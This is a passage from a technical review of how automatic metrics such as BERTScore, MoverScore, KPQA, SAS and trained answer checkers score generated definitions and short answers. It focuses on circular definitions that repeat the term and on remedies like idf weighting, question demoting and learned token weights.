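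In one study, researchers trained the language model BART on Wiktionary entries, giving it a sentence with the term marked. It did no worse on rare words. Its average BLEU score was 10.85 for words that never occurred in a sample of five million web documents and 9.13 for words that occurred more than five times. Retraining it on sentences with the term removed lowered these scores to 4.85 and 5.72. The word's form had evidently helped a great deal, especially with rare words, many of which consist of familiar parts.

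Segonne and Mickus then graded 800 definitions by hand. They called a definition pattern-based if every word in it was either related in form to the term or had little meaning of its own. An example is "resembling or characteristic of clacking" for "clacky". Pattern-based definitions made up 36.5% of the output, and 10% of all definitions directly copied the term. Most of the definitions were fluent, with an average fluency score of 4.37 out of 5, but the average score for factuality was only 2.69.

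In random pairs of one pattern-based definition and one other definition, the pattern-based one had the higher factuality grade about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet BERTScore and most of the other metrics did not differ significantly between the two groups. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing term repetition directly, and it found no reward for it. If anything, BERTScore's scores were too low for the pattern-based definitions, which reused part of the term and were more accurate.

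The pattern-based group mixes useful definitions with empty ones. "Not entertainment", as a definition of "nonentertainment", got full marks for factuality. "Kurkul", a word for a supposedly rich Ukrainian peasant, was defined as "a kurkul", which explains nothing but still got 3 out of 5. It would get 1 on Reid and colleagues' scale. Factuality is a poor test of circular definitions because repeating the term adds no false information. In a comparison with human ratings, graders therefore have to judge whether a definition is informative as well as whether it is true.

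### When circular definitions become more common

Fedorova and colleagues counted how often generated definitions contained the term being defined. They trained three models to define new senses of words, first on data from a competition and then on the same data plus many Wiktionary entries. The table shows the results for Russian.

| Model | BERTScore F1, competition data | BERTScore F1, with Wiktionary | Circular, competition data | Circular, with Wiktionary |
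|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerDictionary | 65.22 | 69.04 | 15.5% | 18.4% |
| mT0DefGen | 66.31 | 67.00 | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Aya-101-DefGen | 68.00 | 68.18 | 10.6% | 19.9% |

For all three models, BERTScore and the share of circular definitions rose together. Someone who looked only at BERTScore would have seen a slight improvement in Aya-101-DefGen and missed that circular definitions had become almost twice as common.

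The circular definitions may not have caused the higher scores. TowerDictionary had the largest gain in BERTScore and the smallest increase in circularity. With the extra data, mT0DefGen and Aya-101-DefGen also made far fewer fluency errors, which may explain their gains. In Finnish, the extra data lowered Aya-101-DefGen's BERTScore from 67.83 to 66.98, while its share of circular definitions rose from 19.2% to 20.7%.

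*Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* (Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of circularity in Belarusian definitions. A definition is fully circular if it contains the term or an inflected form of it, as in "same as book cover" for "book cover". It is partly circular if it contains a word derived from the term, as in "to start one's career and make a debut" for the verb "to debut". Human lexicographers also use related words this way.

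They adapted existing Russian, Norwegian and English definition systems to Belarusian, using between 1% and 100% of about 40,000 training examples. The original language made little difference after training, so the table gives BERTScore only for the originally Russian system.

| Training data used | BERTScore | Fully circular | Partly circular | Not circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.72 | 25.8% | 22.0% | 52.2% |
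| 3% | 70.61 | 32.6% | 32.2% | 35.2% |
| 10% | 71.01 | 31.2% | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| 31% | 71.67 | 14.6% | 35.6% | 49.9% |
| 100% | 72.87 | 11.3% | 35.3% | 53.4% |

As the training data grew, BERTScore rose steadily, while full circularity rose and then fell. When the training data grew from 10% to 31%, full circularity fell by more than half, but BERTScore rose by only 0.66 points. We therefore can't tell from a rise in BERTScore whether circularity has increased or decreased.

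The system trained on 1% of the data also shows why counting repeated terms isn't enough. About half of its definitions were not circular, nearly the same share as for the system trained on all the data, but many of them were wrong. Its definitions averaged 0.32 for informativeness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for the other system.

### Agreement with human ratings

The English and Belarusian studies both measured how well automatic metrics agreed with human ratings of individual definitions. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings for content (factuality in English, informativeness in Belarusian) and for fluency.

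| Metric | English, content | English, fluency | Belarusian, content | Belarusian, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.37 | not significant | – | – |
| chrF (English) or chrF++ (Belarusian) | 0.35 | not significant | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| BLEURT, four versions | – | – | 0.34–0.40 | 0.11–0.14 |

BERTScore agreed with the content ratings better than BLEU did, but still only weakly. In English, it did no better than ROUGE-L, which counts only exact matches. In Belarusian, it did clearly worse than chrF++, which mainly compares character sequences. Belarusian words change form a great deal, but two forms of a word still share many characters. Kazakouskaya and colleagues also point out that BERTScore depends on the quality of its embeddings, which may be poor for a language with little training data.

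The Belarusian ratings came from one native speaker and covered 77 words, so small differences between metrics mean little. Kazakouskaya and colleagues did not calculate the correlation between circularity and any metric, although they had the data for both.

A study of Japanese definitions found similarly weak agreement. Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Lexicography*, asked people to grade GPT-4o's definitions of about 100 words against references that a professional lexicographer had checked. The grades covered four criteria:

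- precision: the share of the generated definitions that describe a sense found in the reference
- recall: the share of the reference's senses that the generated definitions cover
- sense specificity: whether the definitions are distinct from one another
- compliance with a style guide

The best version of BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.329 with the average grade, compared with 0.312 for BLEU and 0.674 for a language model used as a judge. The correlation between one person's grades and another's was 0.577. The definitions were mostly good, with average grades between 87 and 89 out of 100, and small differences in quality are harder for any metric to rank.

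BERTScore's precision and recall also differ from the human grading criteria of the same names. Its precision correlated at only 0.160 with the human grade for precision, and its recall at 0.190 with the grade for recall. BERTScore matches tokens, while the graders matched senses. Dictionaries divide words into senses differently. One learner's dictionary defines "money" once, as the coins and notes people use to buy things, while another also lists the money a person earns. A good entry can therefore score lower because the reference divides the senses differently.

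*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of word matching to grade definitions of recent Korean words, because the same meaning can have many wordings. The grading criteria are semantic adequacy, fluency and factuality. They don't mention circularity by name, so a circular definition's score depends on how strictly the model applies "adequacy".

### A penalty for repeating the term

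*GenOM* (2025) describes a program that penalises definitions that restate their terms. The program uses generated definitions to match medical concepts between databases. Some of these definitions only rearranged the term. For example, "middle cerebral artery infarction" was defined as "infarction of the middle cerebral artery".

To assess the definitions, the developers found the concept with the most similar name in the same database. A language model then graded each definition from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for how well it distinguished the concept from that neighbour. The second grade comes close to asking directly for the distinguishing feature. The sum of the grades, divided by 10, gives a score of up to 1, from which they subtracted a penalty for overlap with the term:

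$$J = \frac{\text{number of words in both term and definition}}{\text{number of different words in either}} \qquad \text{penalty} = \max(0,\; J - 0.5)$$

Common words such as "of" and "the" don't count. The definition of the infarction uses exactly the same four words as its term, so J is 1 and the penalty is 0.5. The term "immune system organ benign neoplasm" is defined as "A benign neoplasm originating in an organ of the immune system". This definition adds only "originating", so J is 5/6 and the penalty is 0.33.

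This penalty works for long medical names but not for short terms. In "a barometer is an instrument that takes barometer readings", the term is one of at least four different words, so J is at most 0.25 and no penalty applies. The formula would also penalise a true and useful rearrangement as heavily as an empty one. A reader who knows what an infarction is may learn something from the definition that restates the name. The grade for distinguishing the concept from its neighbour is therefore the more promising part of the method.

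### The missing test

None of these studies compares the BERTScores of circular and informative definitions of the same terms, and a published test of this kind is hard to find. A researcher could run one by writing four answers for each of 500 terms: a circular answer, an answer with the wrong distinguishing feature, a correct paraphrase and a correct but more specific answer. People would give each answer one grade for truth and another for how much it explained to someone who didn't know the term.

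The main result would be the share of terms for which the circular answer gets a higher BERTScore than the correct paraphrase. With 500 independent terms, the standard error would be at most 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an occasional error from a common one. Precision, recall and F1 should each have a separate result, since they may rank the two answers differently.

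Each answer should also have two versions, one with an opening such as "A barometer is" and one without. If the circular answer scores higher than only the paraphrase without the opening, the shared opening explains its advantage. Each term should likewise have two references, a full sentence and a dictionary-style definition. If a circular answer scores well against the full sentence but not against the dictionary-style definition, the term's presence in the full sentence would explain the score.

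## Changing the weights and the matching

In the osmosis example, the empty answer scores higher partly because all three uses of "osmosis" match the same reference word, and partly because "osmosis" and "is" count as much as the words that explain something. A developer can change either the matching rule or the weights and still score answers by matching tokens.

The reference is "osmosis is the movement of water across a membrane", and the answers are:

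- A, which is empty: "osmosis is the osmosis of osmosis"
- B, which is correct: "water passing through a thin barrier"
- C, which is B with the term: "osmosis is water passing through a thin barrier"

The table gives their scores after each change, with the same assumed similarities as before (0.96 for the same word, 0.90 for related words and 0.82 for unrelated ones).

| Change | A (empty) | B (correct) | C (correct, with the term) |
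|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.919 | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| Each reference word matched once, for precision | 0.898 | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| Every word in both texts matched once, leftover words score 0 | 0.731 | 0.725 | 0.866 |
| Idf weighting | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.913 |
| Optimal transport, equal weights | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.909 |
| Optimal transport, idf weights | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.897 |
| Question words removed | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
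| Question words and function words removed | nothing left | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Weight only on the words that answer the question | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The two transport rows give a single score, because that method has no separate precision and recall. The other rows give F1.

### Matching each word only once

If BERTScore's precision had BLEU's limit of one match per reference word, only one "osmosis" in A could pair with the reference's "osmosis", and the other two would have to settle for an unrelated word:

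$$P_A = \frac{4(0.96) + 2(0.82)}{6} = 0.913$$

This lowers A's F1 from 0.919 to 0.898. B and C repeat nothing, so their scores stay the same. C now scores higher than A, but A still scores 0.006 higher than B. The limit has a small effect because an extra "osmosis" still gets 0.82 without a specific match.

A stricter rule allows each word at most one partner and gives zero to any word without one. *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions using Semantic Similarity Measures* (Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea, 2011) used such a rule to grade students' answers, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. If S is that total, an F1 based on this rule is 2S/(m + n), where m and n are the lengths of the two texts. A and B both have six words, and their totals are 5.48 and 5.44, so A still scores slightly higher. C scores much higher mainly because it has eight words to pair with the reference's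 nine.

This rule therefore penalises short answers. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the one-word answer "Canberra" gets 0.27, while "The capital of Australia is Sydney" gets 0.94. Even the milder limit can penalise a good answer that uses "the" three times when the reference uses it once.

### Idf weighting and repeated terms

Idf weighting seems like a natural remedy because it reduces the influence of words such as "is" and "the". If the test set has 99 references, and the correction that adds one to the counts is used, a word that occurs in n of them gets a weight of log(100/(n + 1)).

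| Words | References containing them | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| is, the, of, a | 99 | 0 |
| movement, water, across, through | 9 | 2.30 |
| membrane | 4 | 3.00 |
| osmosis | 1 | 3.91 |
| passing, thin, barrier | 0 | 4.61 |

A's recall falls from 0.882 to 0.860 because the words it lacks now carry 72% of the reference's weight. But its precision stays at 0.960 because every word in A has an exact match, so no choice of weights can change the average.

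B's precision falls from 0.907 to 0.888 because "passing", "barrier" and "thin" appear in no reference and so get the highest possible weight. "Passing" and "barrier" are good paraphrases but imperfect matches, and "thin" has no match at all. A's lead over B shrinks only from 0.027 to 0.020.

Idf weighting also increases the gain from repeating the term. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a word occurs about once per sentence, but A uses "osmosis" three times. Putting a second "osmosis" in front of C raises its F1 by 0.002 without weighting and by 0.005 with it. Counting each distinct word once would remove this gain, but it wouldn't lower A's score, because the remaining "osmosis" would still match perfectly.

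When each question asks about a different term, that term will often be one of the rarest words in the references. If all 99 references defined osmosis, the word "osmosis" would have a weight of 0. The same answer can therefore score differently depending on the other questions in the test set.

The evidence on idf weighting is mixed. It helped with image captions, and in paraphrase tests Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the AUC from 0.761 to 0.777 on QQP and from 0.685 to 0.693 on PAWS. In translation they found a small benefit in some cases and none in others. For Turkish into English, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.499 to 0.826 across the five real systems, but fell from 0.760 to 0.453 across 10,000 artificial mixtures of their output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states without qualification that idf weighting further improves correlation, a broader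 claim than Zhang and colleagues' results support.

Weighting words by idf made grading less accurate in one study, and a related weighting made little difference in another. When Mohler and colleagues weighted their word pairs by idf, using frequencies from a large collection of British English, the correlation with human grades fell from 0.411 to 0.277. Sultan, Salazar and Sumner (2016), in *Fast and Easy Short Answer Grading with High Accuracy*, weighted words by how often they occurred in Wikipedia pages on the subject and how rare they were elsewhere. Removing these weights lowered their system's correlation only from 0.592 to 0.590.

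Sultan and colleagues give a definition as an example. The question is "What is a stack?", and the reference describes a data structure in which the last item added is the first removed. The important words, "last", "added", "first" and "removed", are common in any subject. A good definition often explains a rare term in common words, so weighting by rarity can give the term the most influence and the explanation the least.

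### MoverScore and optimal transport

MoverScore limits the reuse of words and can weight them at the same time. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, introduced it shortly after BERTScore. The metric assigns each word a share of its text's weight, so that the shares in each text add up to 1. It then finds the cheapest way to move the candidate's weight onto the reference's words, where moving weight between two words costs more the further apart their vectors are:

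$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,d(\mathbf{c}_i,\mathbf{r}_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j F_{ij} = f_i, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = g_j$$

Here F<sub>ij</sub> is the weight moved from candidate word i to reference word j, d is the distance between their vectors, and f<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>j</sub> are the shares of the two words. The first condition requires each candidate word's whole share to be moved, and the second requires each reference word to receive exactly its own share. Without the second condition, each candidate word's whole share would go to the closest reference word, as in BERTScore's precision.

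With equal shares, the three uses of "osmosis" hold half of A's weight, but the reference's "osmosis" can receive only a ninth. The rest has to go to unrelated words. For simplicity, the scores in the table use similarities instead of distances, and A gets

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(0.96) + \tfrac{5}{9}(0.82) = 0.882$$

This equals A's recall, and B's and C's scores also equal their recall. A stays slightly ahead of B because it still gets full credit for "is", "the" and "of".

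MoverScore normally uses idf weights as the shares. This ranks both correct answers, B and C, above A, which changing only the weights or only the matching does not do. The function words drop out, so all of A's weight is on "osmosis", and only 28% of it can be matched to "osmosis" in the reference. A scores 0.860, B 0.878 and C 0.897.

Zhao and colleagues compared both matching methods on translation, using the same BERT embeddings. The new matching made little difference to how well the scores correlated with human ratings of single sentences.

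| Matching method | Czech | German | Finnish | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (BERTScore F1) | 0.655 | 0.681 | 0.821 | 0.712 |
| Optimal transport | 0.651 | 0.686 | 0.823 | 0.710 |

They suggest that contextual embeddings make the choice less important, since each word's vector already contains information about the whole sentence. MoverScore's larger gains came from the embeddings. Using a BERT model further trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, raised the average correlation over seven languages from 0.725 to 0.743.

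Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison and found no consistent gain from optimal transport. With an ordinary BERT model and no other changes, greedy matching had an average correlation of 0.717 over the seven languages, and transport had 0.698. With all of MoverScore's other improvements added to both, the averages were 0.739 for greedy matching and 0.737 for transport.

These tests provide little evidence about term repetition, because translated sentences seldom repeat a content word and a limit on reuse therefore rarely takes effect. The osmosis example suggests that the limit could matter more for circular answers, but nobody seems to have tested this on real ones. In Kaster and colleagues' regressions on translations, MoverScore depended on shared wording about as much as BERTScore did.

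### Removing the question's words

Weighting words by rarity doesn't take the question into account. A simpler method does, by deleting the question's words from both the answer and the reference before comparing them. Mohler and colleagues called this "question demoting". They used it because repeating words from the question is easy and doesn't necessarily show that a student understands anything.

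The idea is older than its name, and Meurers, Ziai and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Answers to Reading Comprehension Questions in Context*, trace it to a 2008 study by Bailey of answers by language learners. In one example, students had to name the major moral question raised by "the Clinton incident". A student could reply that the moral question raised by the Clinton incident "was whatever" and match most of a good answer without giving one.

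For "What is osmosis?", demoting deletes "is" and "osmosis". This makes B and C identical, so C no longer gains from its opening. But A is reduced to "the of", which scores 0.907, while the correct answers score 0.900. Both of A's remaining words have exact matches in the reference, and these outweigh its low recall.

Deleting the function words "is", "the", "of" and "a" as well leaves no words in A, so a program can reasonably give it zero. B and C get 0.905. But adding one word to an answer can restore most of its score. "Osmosis is the process of osmosis" is reduced to "process", and if that counts as related to "movement", the answer scores 0.869. Even after demoting, a score is hard to interpret without a measured floor.

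The table shows how much question demoting improved agreement with human graders. The first three rows give correlations with the graders' grades, and the last two give the share of answers that a program correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Test | Without demoting | With demoting |
|---|---|---|
| Mohler and colleagues, average of 11 similarity measures | 0.387 | 0.406 |
| Mohler and colleagues, one-to-one matching | 0.411 | 0.428 |
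| Sultan and colleagues, full system | 0.571 | 0.592 |
| German reading exercises, University of Kansas | 74.7% | 80.7% |
| German reading exercises, Ohio State University | 74.2% | 81.2% |

The first three results come from the same 2,273 answers to 80 questions from a computer science course. After demoting, all eleven measures correlated better with the grades, by up to 0.046, although the size of the grading errors hardly changed on average. In the system by Sultan and colleagues, demoting mattered more than word weights, word embeddings or answer length, and only the features based on matching words mattered more than demoting.

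In *Approximating Givenness in Content Assessment through Distributional Semantics* (Ziai, De Kuthy and Meurers, 2016), demoting words from the question removed about a quarter of the program's errors on German answers. The effect may be larger than in the computer science data because the German dataset was designed so that half the answers were wrong. The computer science students mostly did well, with average grades of 4.43 and 3.94 out of 5 from the two graders, so there were probably few empty answers to catch.

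None of these programs used BERTScore, so the improvement with BERTScore could be larger or smaller. Later work with contextual embeddings didn't always adopt the step. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Transfer Learning Models on Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2020), which tested models such as ELMo, left demoting and the removal of common words to future work.

The order of the steps also matters. Meurers and colleagues found that deleting words early left broken sentences, which their grammar software handled badly, so they kept the sentences whole and ignored the question's words during matching. Similarly, with BERTScore, the language model should process the complete answer before the program leaves the unwanted tokens out of the averages. The vector for "water" will still reflect that "osmosis" is nearby.

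#### Words that resemble the question's words

Deleting only exact matches with the question misses synonyms and other forms of a word. If the question asks what someone believed and the answer says what they thought, "thought" repeats the idea but is not deleted. Ziai and colleagues tried to catch such cases by also ignoring answer words whose vectors were close to those of words in the question. Accuracy on the test data changed by between −0.2 and +1.2 percentage points, which is too little to say that this helped.

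A broader filter could also do harm when scoring definitions. A filter that recognises related forms would rightly discount "osmotic" in "osmotic movement", which is a poor explanation of osmosis. But it would also delete "obsolescent", the one informative word, from a definition of "obsolescence" as "the state of being obsolescent".

### When the answer is in the question

Demoting fails completely when the correct answer is one of the question's words. For the question "Is osmosis active or passive transport?", the right answer is "passive" and the wrong one is "active". Demoting deletes both answers and the whole reference, leaving nothing to compare.

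Meurers and colleagues saw this problem in their German data. Their program was right about 84.6% of all answers but only four of the seven answers to either/or questions (57.1%). Seven answers are too few for that percentage to mean much, but the researchers traced the low result to the removal of repeated words. They argue that a program should work out what information the question requests instead of checking which words the question has already mentioned.

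Comparisons are also difficult, because a good answer to how osmosis differs from diffusion has to say which is which. Deleting both names from "osmosis moves water, while diffusion can move any particle" leaves two descriptions without saying which process each one describes. An answer that swapped the names would leave the same words in the same order, and only the words' vectors could still reflect the difference. Terms made of ordinary words are another problem, since a good definition of "air pressure" may well need the word "air".

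Mohler et al. and Sultan et al. reduced this risk by computing each similarity score with and without demoting, then training a model to combine them. Someone who uses BERTScore without training a model could at least check whether demoting leaves any content words in the reference, and use the ordinary score if it leaves none. This check would catch the question about active and passive transport but not the comparison.

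### KPQA: learning which words matter

In *KPQA* (Keyphrase Predictor for Question Answering), Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model to identify which words answer a question, rather than deleting words by a fixed rule. They used its output to weight BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE-L.

Lee and colleagues built their training data from SQuAD, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, which pair questions with passages and mark the answer words in each passage. They took the sentence containing those words, or several sentences if the question needed them, and put the question in front. The model learned to pick out the marked words.

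To score an answer, the model reads the question with the reference, and then the question with the candidate. For each text, it outputs one weight per token, and the weights add up to 1. These replace the idf weights:

$$P = \frac{\sum_j w_j \max_i \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j}{\sum_j w_j} \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i v_i \max_j \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of candidate token j, and v<sub>i</sub> is the weight of reference token i. The matching stays greedy.

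In one example, the question is how many steps a hypothesis test has. The reference answer says four steps, and the candidate says seven. Human raters gave the candidate 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.713 because almost all the other words match, but it fell to 0.127 with the learned weights.

#### Agreement with human ratings

Lee and colleagues took 500 questions from MS-MARCO and 500 from AVSD, a set of questions about videos, and collected ratings of two systems' answers to each question. Ten people rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded up to five outlying ratings per answer. They also used existing ratings for two datasets with shorter answers. The table gives the correlation between BERTScore and the human ratings before and after adding their weighting. The "before" scores already include idf weighting.

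| Dataset | Average answer length in words | BERTScore | BERTScore with KPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO | 16.6 | 0.463 | 0.673 |
| AVSD | 9.4 | 0.658 | 0.729 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.7 | 0.785 | 0.782 |
| SemEval | 2.5 | 0.630 | 0.741 |

The gain from the weights on MS-MARCO is far larger than any gain from changing the matching. The weights bring no gain on NarrativeQA, and Lee and colleagues think this is because its answers are often a single word or short phrase, with little to filter out. That can't be the whole explanation, because SemEval's answers are even shorter and the weights helped there.

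Adding KPQA to BERTScore also made it better at choosing between two answers to the same question. The test used pairs of answers whose human ratings differed by more than two points. On 93 pairs from MS-MARCO, BERTScore gave the better answer a higher score 67.7% of the time, and 76.3% with KPQA. On 193 pairs from AVSD, KPQA raised the figure from 78.2% to 81.4%. One answer in each pair was clearly better, so getting nearly a quarter of the MS-MARCO pairs wrong is still poor.

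Part of the gain on MS-MARCO came from training the model on other questions from that dataset. Without them in the training data, the correlation fell from 0.673 to 0.602, which is still well above 0.463. A user with a new kind of question should expect a gain closer to the smaller one.

In the other test, Lee and colleagues trained the model without showing it the questions, and the correlation fell by only 0.016, to 0.657. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what answers usually look like, such as a number or a name in the middle of a sentence.

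Contextual embeddings also added little on this dataset once the words were weighted well. With KPQA's weights, ROUGE-L reached 0.698 and single-word BLEU 0.675, although both count only exact matches. Embeddings may matter more for answers from current models, which are more fluent and varied than those of the systems tested in 2020.

#### KPQA and definitions

In the osmosis example, ideal weights would be zero for "osmosis" and the function words in the reference, and equal for "movement", "water", "across" and "membrane". The content words of B and C would likewise share the weight equally. Both correct answers then score 0.905.

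A still scores 0.884. Its weights must add up to 1 even though nothing in it answers the question, and because all its words match exactly, its precision is 0.960 however the weight is distributed. Only recall can fall, and the similarity between unrelated words keeps it at 0.82. Demoting is better at catching an empty answer because it can leave no words to score.

Real weights will often be worse than these, especially for definitions. Lee and colleagues examined the 100 answers for which BERTScore with KPQA differed most from human judgments. Of these, 31 answered questions asking for a description, and unsuitable weights caused the disagreement in 17 of them. They suggest that such answers may have no clear key phrase, so the whole answer matters. Another 51 of the 100 cases were questions with numerical answers, where the weights caused fewer of the errors. In ten of these, the model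 had given too much weight to units such as "years" or "million".

A false definition can also score well under all of these methods. "Osmosis is the movement of salt across a membrane" differs from the reference in one word. Even if "salt" counts as unrelated to "water", this answer scores between 0.920 and 0.944 in every row of the first table, above A, B and C. For the question about hypothesis tests, KPQA could detect the error by putting nearly all the weight on the number. Here, B would score higher than the false answer only if KPQA put more than about a third of the weight on "water" in the reference and in B, and on "salt" in the false answer. But "movement", "across" and "membrane" are also part of what osmosis means, so a model that identifies key words is unlikely to single out "water".

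## Comparing answers with trained models, entailment and questions

Changing BERTScore's weights or matching does little to catch a false definition that differs from the reference in one word, so other methods drop token matching. Some give both answers to a model trained to compare them, some test whether one answer follows logically from the other, and some turn the reference into questions and check which of them the candidate answers.

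### Answer similarity

*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAS, a metric for cases where an answer is similar in meaning to the reference but shares no words with it. For example, one question asks how many plant species the Amazon region has. The reference is "40,000" and the answer is "tens of thousands". A metric that counts shared words gives this pair 0, while people rated their similarity at 0.50 and SAS gives 0.55.

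SAS is a cross-encoder, which means that it runs the two texts through a language model as a single input. Unlike BERTScore, it can therefore compare the words of both texts in every layer. For English, SAS uses a version of RoBERTa-large trained on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. It outputs a single similarity score. SAS doesn't receive the question, and its training data contained no question-answering pairs.

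Risch and colleagues compared SAS with human labels on pairs of answers from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The labels use a three-level scale, from wrong or dissimilar to correct or equivalent. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, repeated the comparison after removing duplicates and vague questions. The table gives their rank correlations with the human labels, separately for pairs with and without shared words.

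| Metric | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore, ordinary BERT | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore, similarity-trained model | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| SAS | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Much of the improvement over ordinary BERTScore came from training the language model on similar sentences. With a model trained this way, BERTScore did slightly better than SAS on pairs without shared words, even though it still matched tokens greedily. SAS was clearly better only on pairs with shared words, especially in NQ-open.

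All four metrics did badly on NQ-open pairs without shared words, which make up 85% of that dataset. The NQ-open labels record whether an answer is correct, which is hard to judge without the question.

Many of SAS's errors involved names, numbers and synonyms. It scored the pair "11" and "eleven" at 0.09, but at 0.89 in reverse order. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus trained a new embedding model on about 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures. Using it in BERTScore raised the NQ-open correlations from 0.23 to 0.26 and from 0.45 to 0.51.

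Neither study tested circular answers. SAS would probably give "a barometer is an instrument that takes barometer readings" a fairly high score, because the sentence resembles the reference and SAS can't identify which words came from the question.

### Answer equivalence

Similarity is symmetric, but a good answer can contain more than the reference. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, therefore define equivalence in one direction. A candidate can replace the reference if it meets two conditions:

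- It contains at least the same relevant information.
- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

The question determines which information in an answer is relevant. One question in the data is what types of teachers are retiring the most, and the reference answer is "secondary school teachers". The candidate answer "secondary school" is equivalent because the question already mentions teachers. If the question were who is retiring, the same candidate would be wrong.

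Bulian and colleagues trained a BERT model, called BERT matching (BEM), that takes the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer and scores how likely the two answers are to be equivalent. They trained it on 9,090 human-rated examples from SQuAD, in which a question-answering system's answer differed from the reference.

Including the question raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7% in one test, which removed about an eighth of the errors. Adding the Wikipedia passage as well lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The researchers suggest this happened because the passage contains much irrelevant text and few training examples required it.

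The next table compares BEM with other metrics on separate test data. Each metric that gives a graded score uses the cutoff that worked best on the training data. LERC is an earlier metric trained on human ratings of answers.

| Metric | Accuracy | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 70.9% | 0.52 |
| LERC | 80.7% | 0.68 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 82.9% | 0.69 |
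| BEM | 89.8% | 0.79 |

BERTScore did worse than counting shared words. Bulian and colleagues used a small BERT model for it, so a better embedding model might have narrowed the gap. BEM came close to the 92% rate at which two people rating the same example agreed. It also agreed with the researchers' own assessment on 87% of 300 answers from NQ-open, a dataset it was not trained on.

An answer that only repeats the question's term is not equivalent to an informative reference under Bulian and colleagues' definition, because it leaves out the relevant information. BEM would probably reject many such answers, but this is an inference. Its training answers were short phrases that systems had copied from Wikipedia passages, so few of them were probably circular definitions.

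BEM has more trouble with added detail. In a small experiment, it generally accepted answers that were more specific than the reference, such as one with a middle name or a more exact date. A language model may have invented that detail, and BEM has no source to check it against.

### Small answer checkers in 2025 and 2026

Newer answer checkers do the same job as BEM but are trained on long answers from current language models. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained checkers with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on about 43,000 examples labelled by GPT-4o and people. A checker receives the question, the full response and the reference, and decides whether the response is correct. On short factual answers from datasets outside the training data, the smallest checker was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4o.

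These figures depend on how difficult the examples are. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test by removing answers that three smaller language models all judged the same way. They also trained their own checkers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Checker | Knowledge questions | Average over four subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
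| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 87.1 | 79.8 |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 95.1 | 90.8 |

CompassVerifier had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, a small trained checker can compete with a much larger general model on this task.

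Liu and colleagues also tested whether models recognise responses that repeat themselves excessively. Their benchmark labels these "invalid", along with responses that break off or refuse to answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse on this label than on correct and incorrect answers, and a manual check found that general models often missed repeated or cut-off text. These results don't show how models treat circular definitions, which can be short and fluent.

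The smallest recent checker is close to BEM in design. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters on about a million answers labelled by a larger language model. People who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 97.5% of them. The checker takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor.

| Type of question | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without the question |
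|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Answers found in a passage | 89.2% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Including the question made little difference when the answer was a letter or a number. It mattered more for answers taken from a passage, which are closer to ordinary language, so it may also help with definitions.

None of these checkers is mainly for definitions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used only questions with clearly right or wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues excluded open-ended questions from their test. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that an incomplete or ambiguous reference can lead to wrong decisions, and *VerifyBench* (2025) warns that trained checkers may be too lenient. A circular answer tests leniency directly because it is on topic and contains no false statement.

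### Entailment in both directions

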